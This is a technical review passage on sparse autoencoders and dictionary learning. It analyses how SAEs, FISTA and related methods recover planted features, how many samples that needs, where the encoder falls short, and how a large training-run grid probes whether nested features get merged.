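| 100 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Oracle FISTA jumped to a near-perfect MCC once d/m passed a critical value, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues judge consistent with the factor of 2 in the rule. DL-FISTA followed the same pattern but needed more dimensions to reach the same score. The SAEs also improved with more dimensions, but levelled off at an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5, even where FISTA was close to perfect.

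The jump also got steeper as m grew, which is the sign of a real transition. Changing m at fixed k also changes k/m, so comparing panels down a column of the table mixes two effects. Two pairs of panels in the grid avoid this by doubling both k and m. Going from 5 active features out of 50 to 10 out of 100 keeps k/m at 0.1, and the predicted transition stays at 0.46. Going from 5 out of 100 to 10 out of 200 keeps k/m at 0.05, and the predicted transition stays at 0.30.

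The agreement with the L1 rule is looser than it appears. For k/m = 0.1, Donoho and Tanner's curve puts the true L1 transition at d/m of about 0.33 if the algorithm allows coefficients of either sign, and about 0.27 if it uses the fact that they are nonnegative. Those figures are for infinitely large problems and exact L1 minimisation. FISTA here had a finite penalty and at most a few hundred features, and both would raise the d/m needed for a near-perfect score. The sweep therefore supports the rule as a safe estimate of how many dimensions are enough, but doesn't show that recovery begins at that number.

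The SAEs show no comparable transition. If they were solving the same problem slightly less efficiently, their curves would look like DL-FISTA's, shifted to the right but still ending near 1.

### Varying the number of samples

A shortage of data could explain a low plateau, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues also varied the number of training samples from 100 to 100,000. They used 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 features active per sample, which barely satisfies the L1 rule.

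| Learner | MCC |
|---|---|
| DL-FISTA, 100 samples | about 0.5 |
| DL-FISTA, 1,000 samples | about 0.98 |
| TopK and ReLU SAEs | level off at 0.35 to 0.45 |
| JumpReLU SAE | falls from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as samples increase |

The paper doesn't compare these results with the dictionary-learning thresholds from physics, but its settings allow the comparison. With delta = 0.47 and rho = 0.1, the counting threshold is 0.47/(0.47 − 0.1) = 1.27 samples per feature, or about 127 samples. DL-FISTA's first point is just below this threshold, where exact recovery is impossible, and nearly all of its improvement has occurred by 1,000 samples.

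The rise therefore spans both the counting threshold and the message-passing predictions. Message passing should start to learn at 1/delta samples per feature (213 samples here), and its threshold for full recovery is probably between 200 and 400 samples, based on the published values for delta = 0.5. Testing which threshold matters would require many points between 100 and 1,000 samples, and several dictionary sizes with the same ratios.

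Sakata and Kabashima's 2012 estimate of the data needed looks too high. They calculated that a learner that only minimises reconstruction error needs about 255 samples per feature on almost the same problem, with 50 dimensions instead of 47. DL-FISTA came close to full recovery with 10 samples per feature, perhaps because its L1 penalty favours some dictionaries over others that fit equally well.

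The SAEs had up to 100,000 samples, about 790 times the counting threshold and 100 times what DL-FISTA needed, so a lack of information in the data can't explain their scores. On the held-out combinations, a classifier trained on DL-FISTA's codes was 88% accurate at predicting whether feature 1's coefficient exceeded 0.5. The linear probe was 68% accurate, and all the SAEs did worse.

JumpReLU's decline needs a different explanation from the plateau. An MCC below 0.1 is well under what a random dictionary gets with FISTA, so the SAE's training probably went wrong, for example by leaving many latents inactive or nearly identical. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that additional training led it to a poor local solution. If they trained for the same number of passes at every dataset size, the SAE received a thousand times as many updates on the largest dataset as on the smallest, and those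 updates could have caused the decline rather than the data.

### Varying the number of features

The next sweep raised the number of features from 50 to 10,000, with 10 of them active and 5,000 training samples throughout. Oracle FISTA kept an MCC of at least 0.95. DL-FISTA did well with few features but fell to about 0.3 at 10,000, and the SAEs again stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck for every method, and that the field needs algorithms that scale better.

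The fixed number of samples undermines that conclusion. The counting threshold is always above one sample per feature, so no algorithm can recover the two largest dictionaries from 5,000 samples. The table below gives the thresholds, assuming d follows the L1 rule. The last column, m²/d, is the number of samples at which message passing should start to learn.

| Features (m) | Dimensions (d) | Samples per feature | Counting threshold (samples) | Message passing starts to learn (samples) |
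|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 100 | 72 | 76 |
| 100 | 47 | 50 | 127 | 213 |
| 500 | 79 | 10 | 572 | 3,165 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 5 | 1,120 | 10,753 |
| 5,000 | 125 | 1 | 5,435 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 0.5 | 10,775 | about 719,000 |

At 10,000 features, each feature is active in only about five training samples.

DL-FISTA's results fit the last column surprisingly well. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the limit of successful dictionary learning at 500 features in one place and at 1,000 in another. Their 5,000 samples exceed the message-passing figure at 500 features, but are only half of it at 1,000 and a fortieth of it at 5,000. The match may be a coincidence, because DL-FISTA is a different algorithm, the prediction is for coefficients with mean zero, and a single value of p can't establish a threshold. But it is a good reason to rerun the sweep with more samples before attributing the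 failures to the algorithm.

The SAEs' scores are therefore evidence against SAEs at 50 to 1,000 features, but not at 5,000 or 10,000. The scores in the smaller range count because the number of samples exceeds the counting threshold and, at up to 500 features, DL-FISTA succeeded with the same amount of data.

The description of this sweep is also inconsistent: d/m is fixed in the main text, but d follows the L1 rule in the figure captions. The captions are probably right, given the linear probe's score. A sample has only d numbers, so if the features are independent and have equal variance, a linear readout can explain at most a fraction d/m of their variance on average. The average correlation then can't exceed √(d/m). At 10,000 features, the L1 rule gives a ceiling of 0.12, and the probe scored 0.07. With d/m fixed at 0.47, the ceiling would have been 0.69 at every size, which makes such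 a low score hard to explain. If d did follow the rule, overcompleteness rose from 1.5 to 72 in the same sweep, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more features from the effect of packing them more tightly.

### Varying the number of active features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also varied k with 1,000 features, again adding dimensions to satisfy the L1 rule. The SAEs' MCC stayed at its plateau for every k. The researchers describe per-sample methods as degrading gracefully, but this is true mainly of oracle FISTA.

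The difference is clearest on the held-out combinations. The metric there was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sample where feature 1's coefficient exceeds 0.5 gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen sample where it doesn't. Activations came from the single latent that best separated the two groups on familiar combinations. Guessing gives 0.5. As k grew, oracle FISTA stayed near 1.0, while both DL-FISTA and the SAEs drifted towards 0.5. The linear probe only fell from 0.97 to 0.88, but it had trained on the true coefficients. With a classifier trained on all the latents, DL-FISTA beat the probe up to about 10 active features and then fell sharply.

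Counting measurements doesn't predict this collapse. With 1,000 features, and with the dimension increased as the L1 rule requires, going from 10 active features to 100 would raise the counting threshold only from 1.12 to 1.28 samples per feature. The number of samples at which message passing starts to learn would even fall, from about 10,800 to 2,200.

The search itself is a more likely cause. DL-FISTA has to improve a bad dictionary using codes computed with that dictionary, and when more features are active, each wrong direction introduces errors into more of each code. Message passing also gets stuck more easily as k/m rises.

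### How sparse the autoencoders were

At small m, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, too many to be usefully sparse. With 100 latents and 10 active features, about 90 latents fired on a typical sample when only about 10 should have.

A weak penalty is the likely reason. The SAEs trained with a penalty weight of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. Assuming the standard loss, which multiplies this weight by the sum of the activations, the penalty on the true code would be about 0.0005, since its 10 active features add up to about 5. The average squared length of a sample is about 3.3, so removing a reconstruction error of just 0.02% of that would lower the loss more than making the code sparse.

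Without real pressure towards sparsity, an SAE can reconstruct the data without learning the true dictionary. With 90 active latents in 47 dimensions, it can use almost any set of directions that spans the space. Such an SAE is also nearly linear, since a ReLU has no effect on a latent that is always on. The linear ceiling of √(d/m), which is 0.69 in the sample sweep, therefore applies approximately, and only well-chosen readouts would reach it. Extra samples don't help with either problem.

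The plateau for these two types may therefore be due more to the penalty than to SAEs themselves. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied only the penalty that FISTA used to compute codes with a finished SAE's dictionary, over three orders of magnitude. Changing that penalty can't fix a dictionary that the SAE learned with too weak a sparsity penalty. A fair test would vary the SAE's own penalty and report the scores at L0 = k.

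With 5,000 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were sparser but still far from 10 latents per sample:

| SAE, 5,000 features | Latents active | Precision | Correct latents per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.009 | about 1 |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.005 | about 1.5 |
| TopK | about 10 | 0.03 | about 0.3 |

Picking latents at random would give a precision of 0.002, so all three had learned something, but very little. Precision would have been low anyway because there were too few samples at this size.

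### Why TopK scores both 0.4 and 0.87

TopK avoids the problem with the penalty because it fixes the number of active latents, and these experiments used the correct number. It still levelled off at around 0.4 in the sample sweep, like the ReLU SAE. But in another experiment with 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an MCC of about 0.87 for TopK.

The two figures measure different things. In the sample sweep, the codes come from the SAE's own encoder. The 0.87 comes from an experiment that used the TopK decoder as the starting dictionary for DL-FISTA, so FISTA computed the codes. It was also measured on the held-out combinations, where no feature in the first half of the dictionary fires except feature 1. Features that never fire have no correlation to measure, so the score can reflect only about half of the features.

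Other measurements from the same TopK SAE support this reading. Its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the planted ones, and about 90% of them were close to the truth, so the decoder had recovered most of the dictionary. But about half the latents its encoder selected were wrong (precision 0.49).

A precision of 0.49 is enough to produce the low score. Suppose a latent and its feature are each active in 10% of samples and both active in 4.9%. Their on-off patterns then have a correlation of (0.049 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.43, which is within the range where TopK levelled off.

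Many of these errors would happen even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose an encoder measured the sample's overlap with each true direction and kept the 10 largest. In 47 dimensions, interference from 10 active features gives each inactive direction a random overlap with a standard deviation of about 0.27, while the true coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By a rough calculation, between five and six of the 10 latents would be correct. TopK's trained encoder did only slightly worse.

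The plateau at m = 100 covers two different outcomes. TopK learned most of the directions but computed poor codes, whereas the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs learned worse directions and their codes were hardly sparse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the one-pass encoder in the conference version of the paper. In the preprint, they replace the encoder with FISTA to separate its effect from that of the learned dictionary, and they blame the dictionary.

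It is less clear how long TopK's advantage lasts as the dictionary grows. According to the preprint's main text, the advantage vanishes at scale, with cosines of 0.2 to 0.35 at 5,000 features, but according to a figure caption, TopK stays above 0.9 at every size. The precision of 0.03 at 5,000 features fits the main text better.

### Data budgets on real language models

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) also varied the amount of training data, but on real activations, with no true dictionary to compare against. The study trained four types of SAE on activations from three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each result with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

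The comparison matches the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counts as strictly matched if both matchings pick the same partner and both cosines are above 0.7. For the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the share of strictly matched latents rose steadily:

| SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
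| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these budgets, often with as few as 5 million tokens. So on real activations too, an SAE can reconstruct its data well long before its directions stabilize.

More latents match under the looser criterion. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.45. Some matched latents had little in common. In one medium-similarity pair from the ReLU SAEs, an automated description linked the 5-million-token latent to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

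These percentages measure reproducibility between runs, not recovery, because the reference is itself an SAE and two SAEs can learn the same wrong direction. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on smaller and larger datasets converge to the same features as both datasets grow, assuming that the training objective has a single best set of features and that training finds it. Even under these assumptions, the proof does not show that these are the features the language model uses.

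The examples also suggest that the runs were not independent. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index in both SAEs, such as latent 1507 with latent 1507. With thousands of latents, this would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared starting weights, and SAEs with different ones might agree less.

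The real-data percentages rise with much more data than DL-FISTA needed for its rise between 100 and 1,000 samples, so the two rises may not be the same effect. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, one of the widths in the study, the smallest dataset of 5 million tokens provides about 300 tokens per latent, while DL-FISTA needed no more than 10 samples per feature. Real features have very unequal frequencies, which could account for much of the difference. A feature that fires once in a million tokens appears about five times in the smallest dataset and about 500 times in the largest.

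The amount of training may also have differed between budgets. Ghosh and colleagues say that every budget used the same number of optimisation steps, but also that each activation was used only once. These can't both be true if the budgets count activations. In batches of 2,048, using each activation once gives about 2,400 updates for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million. If the runs worked this way, the smallest one ended before its sparsity penalty had finished its 5,000-step warm-up, and some of the improvement with more tokens came from longer training.

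## Whether the encoder or the learned dictionary causes the shortfall

An SAE's codes can be wrong because its decoder directions are wrong, or because its encoder picks the wrong latents even though the directions are good. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-layer encoder makes errors even when the directions are right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with FISTA, saw little improvement and attributed the errors to the dictionary. Choi and colleagues made the same replacement on other data and saw large improvements. These results are compatible because a better code helps a lot when the directions are nearly right but hardly at all otherwise.

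### Why one layer cannot compute the optimal code

The theorem covers noiseless samples with up to k of m features active, where k is at least 2. The number of dimensions d is smaller than m but at least k ln(m/k), and the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, so different codes give different samples. Under these conditions, an encoder that multiplies the sample by one matrix and then applies a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every code exactly, although an ideal method could.

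The reason is easiest to see for a single latent. Let e₁ be the encoder's weight vector for feature 1, and suppose that features 1 and 2 are active with coefficients a₁ and a₂. Before the nonlinearity, the latent's value is

a₁(e₁·f₁) + a₂(e₁·f₂).

A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so this sum must equal a₁ whatever the value of a₂. That is possible only if e₁ is perpendicular to f₂. The same argument applies to every other feature, so e₁ must be perpendicular to every feature direction except f₁. But with more features than dimensions, those other directions generally span the whole space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. In that case e₁ must be zero, and the latent never responds to its feature.

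O'Neill and colleagues express this in terms of matrix rank. Recovering the latents perfectly would require m independent measurements of a sample that has only d dimensions. TopK and JumpReLU also leave the values they select unchanged, so the argument rules out exact recovery for them too.

The theorem shows only that no such encoder can recover every possible code exactly, not how large the error is. O'Neill and colleagues explain that this doesn't conflict with earlier theorems, which showed that an encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right active features for most random samples. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or to methods that refine a code repeatedly.

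*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for random, noisy data. In its model, features switch on independently and always with the same strength. The best estimate of whether a feature is active is the probability that it is, given the sample. If the feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the sample's entries gives this probability for every sample, because the evidence for one feature depends on how much of the sample the other explains.

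### How much a better encoder gains

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on a small problem with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They compared an SAE with three alternatives. The first used a multilayer perceptron (MLP) as its encoder, which adds hidden layers before the code. The second was sparse coding, which optimises each code separately and learns its own dictionary. The third kept the SAE's dictionary but optimised the codes at test time. They scored each method by MCC on the codes.

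| What the learner is given | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | The widest MLP scores about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder |
| The true dictionary | The MLP scores nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and test-time optimisation scores highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scores over 10% higher than the other three, which are close together |

Test-time optimisation gave the best codes with the true dictionary but almost no benefit with the SAE's learned dictionary. This was an early sign that how much better inference helps depends on the dictionary.

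A lack of data doesn't explain these gaps. There were 1,024 training samples, or 64 per feature, well above the counting threshold of 1.6. But the problem had only 8 dimensions and the L1 rule requires about 10, which may be why even the best method reached an MCC of only about 0.75 with the true dictionary. A larger test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, had 200 dimensions, more than the 156 the rule requires. When trained on the true codes in that test, the MLP beat the SAE by slightly more than it had in the smaller problem.

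The signs of the coefficients complicate the comparison with sparse coding. The coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, so half were negative, and a ReLU latent cannot output a negative number. Even a latent that matched every positive coefficient exactly and was zero elsewhere would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with its feature. The sparse-coding objective allows negative codes, and part of its lead may come from this rather than from optimising each sample. The MLP's lead over the SAE is more convincing because both end in the same kind of nonlinearity.

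A stronger encoder can still fail on feature combinations that were absent from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to an SAE encoder in a toy problem with three features and two dimensions, where features 1 and 3 were never active together in training. The larger encoder recovered the combinations seen in training almost perfectly, but when features 1 and 3 appeared together, it assigned every sample to one of those earlier combinations. FISTA is not trained, so it cannot learn this error.

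### Replacing the encoder of a trained autoencoder

Researchers had already tried the replacement on language models. In an appendix, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs as a weak method for finding sparse codes. The experiments there kept the trained decoder but computed the codes with gradient pursuit, which adds latents step by step to reduce the remaining error. This allowed L0 to vary without retraining. But a language model's true codes are unknown, so the experiments could measure only how well the reconstruction preserved the model's performance.

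Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the replacement on planted data with 10 active features and 5,000 samples. They computed three codes from each SAE's dictionary: one from the SAE's encoder, one from FISTA starting at zero, and one from FISTA starting at the encoder's output. All three had an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4. DL-FISTA, which learned its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. That range must exclude the largest dictionaries, where DL-FISTA fell to about 0.3.

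Starting FISTA from the encoder's output made no difference after 100 iterations. With a fixed dictionary, the L1 problem has no false minima where FISTA could get stuck, so both starting points lead to the same answer. After only 1 to 10 iterations, starting from the encoder's output gave TopK a modest advantage and the other types almost none.

The lengths of the decoder vectors do not explain the shortfall. They were about right, and correcting them exactly did not raise the MCC, so the errors were in the vectors' directions. With 5,000 features, recomputing the best activations for the latents the encoder had selected lowered the MCC. That fits the SAEs' very low precision at this size, because better magnitudes can't help when nearly all the selected latents are wrong.

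FISTA's penalty, which was far larger than the SAEs' training penalty, could also have caused the shortfall. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied it, the MCC with the true dictionary peaked at about 0.95, for penalties between 0.1 and 0.5. Most of the SAE dictionaries did best with a penalty of about 0.5, but their MCC stayed far below that of the true dictionary at every penalty. With the best penalty, FISTA did improve on the encoders of some SAEs. In one example with 5,000 features, it reached an MCC of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the SAE encoder. The gain is modest, but the claim that a new encoder doesn't help is too strong.

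Most of the failure comes from the learned directions, whose cosines with the true directions averaged between 0.33 and 0.93, depending on the type of SAE. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, random directions would score roughly 0.35, so an SAE at the bottom of that range may have learned almost nothing. At 5,000 features, the SAEs scored 0.2 to 0.35 and DL-FISTA about 0.25. Random directions would score about 0.33 at that size if d followed the L1 rule.

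The 5,000-feature results therefore can't show whether SAE training caused the bad dictionary, especially since the number of samples was below the counting threshold. Replacing the encoder at this size amounts to running FISTA on a nearly random dictionary.

### The TopK exception

TopK at 100 features was different, since its decoder had already recovered most of the dictionary (average cosine 0.93). The experiment that went on improving this decoder with DL-FISTA gives, together with the sample sweep, a rough breakdown of TopK's errors:

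| Codes | Dictionary | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| TopK encoder | TopK decoder | about 0.4 |
| FISTA | TopK decoder | 0.87 |
| FISTA | TopK decoder after 5 rounds of dictionary learning | 0.94 |

Replacing the encoder more than doubled the score, while correcting the dictionary added only 0.07, so the encoder was by far the larger problem for this SAE. The breakdown is approximate because the first score is for familiar combinations of features and the other two are for held-out ones. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and it contradicts the paper's general conclusion.

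From a random dictionary, DL-FISTA started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Starting from ReLU and JumpReLU decoders saved 20 to 50 rounds, so they contained some useful information too. The final MCC was the same from either start. An SAE's dictionary can therefore be inaccurate but close enough for a better algorithm to correct. The round counts exclude the time spent training the SAE, so they don't show that the combined method is faster. With 5,000 or more features, the advantage of starting from an SAE's dictionary disappeared.

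The paper is inconsistent about what causes the shortfall. The abstract and main text identify the dictionary as the bottleneck, but the appendix on varying d/m concludes that "the amortised encoder remains the bottleneck". Another appendix reports that running FISTA on the SAE dictionaries "consistently" improved on the SAEs' own codes, while the main text reports no meaningful improvement.

At 5,000 features, TopK's precision is about 0.5 in the captions but 0.03 in the text, and its cosines also differ between the two. The text is more plausible on both points. With 10 active features per sample and 5,000 samples, each feature appears only about 10 times, and cosines above 0.9 would mean that TopK had nearly recovered a dictionary from fewer samples than the counting threshold. The caption for the head-start experiment gives 5,000 features, but the text gives 100, which fits the scores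 much better.

### When a better code helps

Choi and colleagues tested replacing the encoder on dictionaries of very different quality. Their data had 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features out of 3,072 to 12,288. They trained each SAE on a million samples, froze its decoder and computed new codes with FISTA. Under the L1 rule, these settings need at most 639 dimensions, so L1 coding should work well with the true dictionary. They also had at least 81 samples per feature, well above the counting threshold of 1.1.

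The last column below is the share of the encoder's shortfall from a perfect MCC that FISTA removed, calculated from the published scores.

| SAE | Features | Decoder cosine | MCC, encoder | MCC, FISTA | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
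| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0% |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0% |

When the learned directions are good, the encoder accounts for most of the shortfall. For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, FISTA raised the explained variance from 66% to 89%. FISTA gained almost nothing when the directions were poor.

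Choi and colleagues repeated the test on 24 more decoders, trained on data in which some features were more common than others. Of all 32 decoders, five had an average cosine above 0.9, and FISTA raised their MCC by 0.09 to 0.18. Another 16 had an average cosine below 0.5, and none gained more than 0.03.

Geometry explains the pattern. If a learned direction has a cosine of c with the true one, the best multiple of it still misses a share 1 − c² of the feature's squared length. At a cosine of 0.98 the missing share is 4%, which FISTA can mostly leave unfitted. At 0.37 it is 86%, and FISTA activates other latents to fit the remainder, which produces false alarms. With such an inaccurate dictionary, better optimisation does not necessarily identify the true features better. Because of the sparsity penalty, it can also lower the explained variance, which fell from 27% to 25% for the ReLU SAE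 with 12,288 features.

This reconciles the two studies. Most of the SAEs that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested had poor dictionaries, so FISTA could help little. Their TopK SAE at 100 features had a good dictionary, and FISTA raised its score sharply, much as it did for the good decoders in the table above.

### How the encoder affects the dictionary

Replacing an encoder after training shows how much better the codes could be with the finished dictionary, but not why the dictionary turned out badly. During training, the decoder updates depend on the codes. If a latent fires for the wrong feature, the update pulls the latent's decoder direction towards that feature, and the worse direction leads to further coding errors. Vafaii and colleagues describe this feedback and conclude that training needs both better inference and better dictionary learning.

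The small experiment by O'Neill and colleagues supports this. When the methods had to find both the codes and the dictionary, the MLP and sparse coding learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's. The MLP had the same kind of decoder as the SAE, which suggests the encoder is one reason the SAE's dictionary was worse. However, all three methods were basic implementations, and a standard dictionary-learning algorithm from a software library beat them.

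Vafaii and colleagues removed the encoder. In their method, BeFOND, latents with overlapping directions suppress each other over repeated updates, so once one latent explains part of a sample, the others become less active. When they turned this suppression off, feature recovery got worse, and the drop was larger when the features overlapped more. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns from rare features, so its advantage over ordinary SAEs doesn't come only from better codes.

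Choi and colleagues used FISTA throughout training instead of only at the end. Their method, ConSDL, recovered the codes and dictionary almost perfectly in every synthetic setting, including the one with 12,288 features where the ReLU and TopK decoders had cosines of 0.37 and 0.18. A lack of data therefore can't explain those two failures. But FISTA may not account for all of the improvement, because ConSDL makes two other changes. It recalculates the activations of the latents FISTA has chosen, this time without the sparsity penalty, and it penalises similar directions that are active on the same sample.

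Choi and colleagues tested these changes separately only on real activations. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, training with FISTA alone left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead, meaning they never activated. Recalculating the activations as well eliminated the dead latents and raised the average cosine similarity between dictionaries from different training runs from 0.29 to 0.84. On CLIP, an image model, FISTA alone left no dead latents and the similarity was already 0.84. Replacing the encoder was enough to produce consistent directions on CLIP, but on Pythia-160M the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty was also a problem.

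## A grid of 3,500 training runs with no full recovery

Plascencia trained 3,500 SAEs with an L1 penalty on data generated from a dictionary of 256 features, and none recovered the whole dictionary. None merged two features into one latent either, although the experiment was designed to find out when that happens. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of the directions they learned were far from those in the dictionary.

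### Why a trained autoencoder might merge features

The mathematician Lionel Levine proposed the experiment as problem O43 in the agenda Math for AI Safety. Classical theory guarantees that sparse data determine their dictionary if the active features vary enough from sample to sample. But features in real networks tend to occur together, as Levine points out in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians. He asks when the best dictionary still consists of the true directions, and when it merges features that occur together.

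Nested features are the simplest case. Suppose a child feature, such as "dog", fires only when its parent, "animal", does. Let the parent's direction be (1, 0) and the child's (0, 1), with coefficients of 1, so a sample with both features is (1, 1). The true dictionary reproduces this sample with two activations of 1, which total 2. A dictionary with the parent and the merged direction (0.71, 0.71) uses one activation of 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the parent alone with one activation of 1, so the L1 penalty favours the dictionary with the merged direction.

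Levine's agenda includes a proof that merging is optimal for two nested features if an optimiser finds the best code for each sample. O43 is the question of what a trained SAE does with many features.

### The protocol

The planted dictionary has 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, so it is four times overcomplete. Each feature is active with probability 1/32, so a sample has eight active features on average, and active coefficients are uniform between 1 and 2. Training uses 262,144 noiseless samples, and evaluation uses 65,536 fresh samples.

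The generator groups the features into 128 pairs and nests a chosen fraction of them. In a nested pair, the parent still fires with probability 1/32, but the child can fire only when its parent does, and then with probability 1/32, or one in 1,024 samples overall. The nesting fraction ranges from 0, where all features are independent, to 1, where every feature is a parent or a child.

Each run trains a standard ReLU SAE whose decoder directions have length 1. The SAE minimises half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the activations. The grid combines eleven nesting fractions, five values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and widths of 128, 256 and 512 latents, for a total of 165 settings with 20 random starts each.

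O43 specifies 200,000 updates, each using the gradient over all the training samples. This took 10 to 17 hours per setting, which was too slow for the whole grid, so Plascencia ran ten settings this way, for a total of 200 runs. He then covered all 165 settings with random batches of 4,096 samples, which took about ten minutes per setting.

The protocol defines three outcomes:

- **Recovery:** a one-to-one matching gives every true feature a latent with a cosine of at least 0.95.
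- **Merge:** an active latent lies within 0.05 of a combination of two true features, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each, and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with either one.
- **Split:** two or more active latents have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same feature.

The merge test is much stricter than the recovery test. A latent can point up to 18 degrees away from a feature and still count as recovering it, but a merged latent can point only about 3 degrees out of the plane of its two features. The merge test also ignores mixtures of three or more features. Plascencia checked that his code detects the merged solution from the two-feature proof, so a bug is unlikely to explain why he found no merges. But that finding applies only to clean mixtures of two features.

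### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

The table shows averages over the 20 full-batch runs in each setting. The matched share is the fraction of true features that have their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. L0 comes from the published activation densities, and the number in brackets is the true average number of active features.

| Nesting | Penalty | Width | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 or above | Matched share | L0 (true k) |
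|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0.000 | 80 (6.1) |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 0.001 | 75 (6.1) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 0.001 | 78 (6.1) |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 0.005 | 115 (6.1) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 122 (6.1) |
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.580 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 123 (8.0) |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.589 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 123 (7.2) |
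| 0.8 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.538 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 120 (4.9) |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.473 | 0.2 | 0.000 | 115 (4.1) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 0.036 | 120 (6.1) |

Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. The squared reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of a sample's squared length, yet the median best cosine was only 0.47 to 0.73. A set of 256 random latents would give about 0.35, so the SAEs had learned something about the dictionary, but only a small minority of features had a closely aligned latent. Even with a looser threshold of 0.90, the best setting found only 34 of the 256 features.

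The SAEs' codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. The figure of 10 comes from the widest SAE and compares the fraction of latents that were active. By number of active latents, that SAE's codes were about 20 times too dense, and the range across settings was 12 to 28. Plascencia counts a latent as active if its activation is above 0.00000001, so some of these latents may contribute almost nothing.

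The best penalty was 0.003, where 23 features reached a cosine of 0.90. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 made the codes denser, increasing L0 from 78 to 122. This is possible because an L1 penalty limits the sum of the activations, and many small activations can still have a low sum. At 0.01, nearly half of the latents were active on a typical sample, about what one would expect if each latent fired whenever the sample lay on its side of the origin.

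Doubling the width from 256 to 512 had the largest effect on the matched share. With a penalty of 0.001, the share rose from 0.001 to 0.036, or about 9 features per run. The median best cosine rose by 0.14, while random directions would gain only about 0.03 from the extra latents. Width 512 with a penalty of 0.001 accounts for about 185 of the 215 matches in all 200 runs. It was also the only full-batch setting with splits, which occurred in 5 of its 20 runs.

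The same pattern held in all 3,300 minibatch runs, with no recoveries and no merges. A third of these runs had only 128 latents, too few to match 256 features one to one. Full recovery was possible in the other 2,200 and in the 200 full-batch runs, for a total of 2,400. The highest matched share in any minibatch setting was 0.046, or about 12 features, with 512 latents, a penalty of 0.001 and no nesting.

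### Longer training and a different optimiser

Plascencia tested two simple explanations at the best penalty, with 256 latents and a nesting fraction of 0.5.

Longer training barely improved recovery. In all the runs, the reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, and the penalty then slowly rotated the directions. Doubling the training to 400,000 updates raised the median best cosine from 0.727 to 0.729, and the number of features with a best cosine above 0.90 stayed at about 23.

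The other was the unusual full-batch optimiser. Minibatch training reached a median of 0.739 after about 60,000 updates and stayed flat for another 140,000. It took less than ten minutes, compared with ten hours for full-batch training, and ended with slightly fewer features above 0.95.

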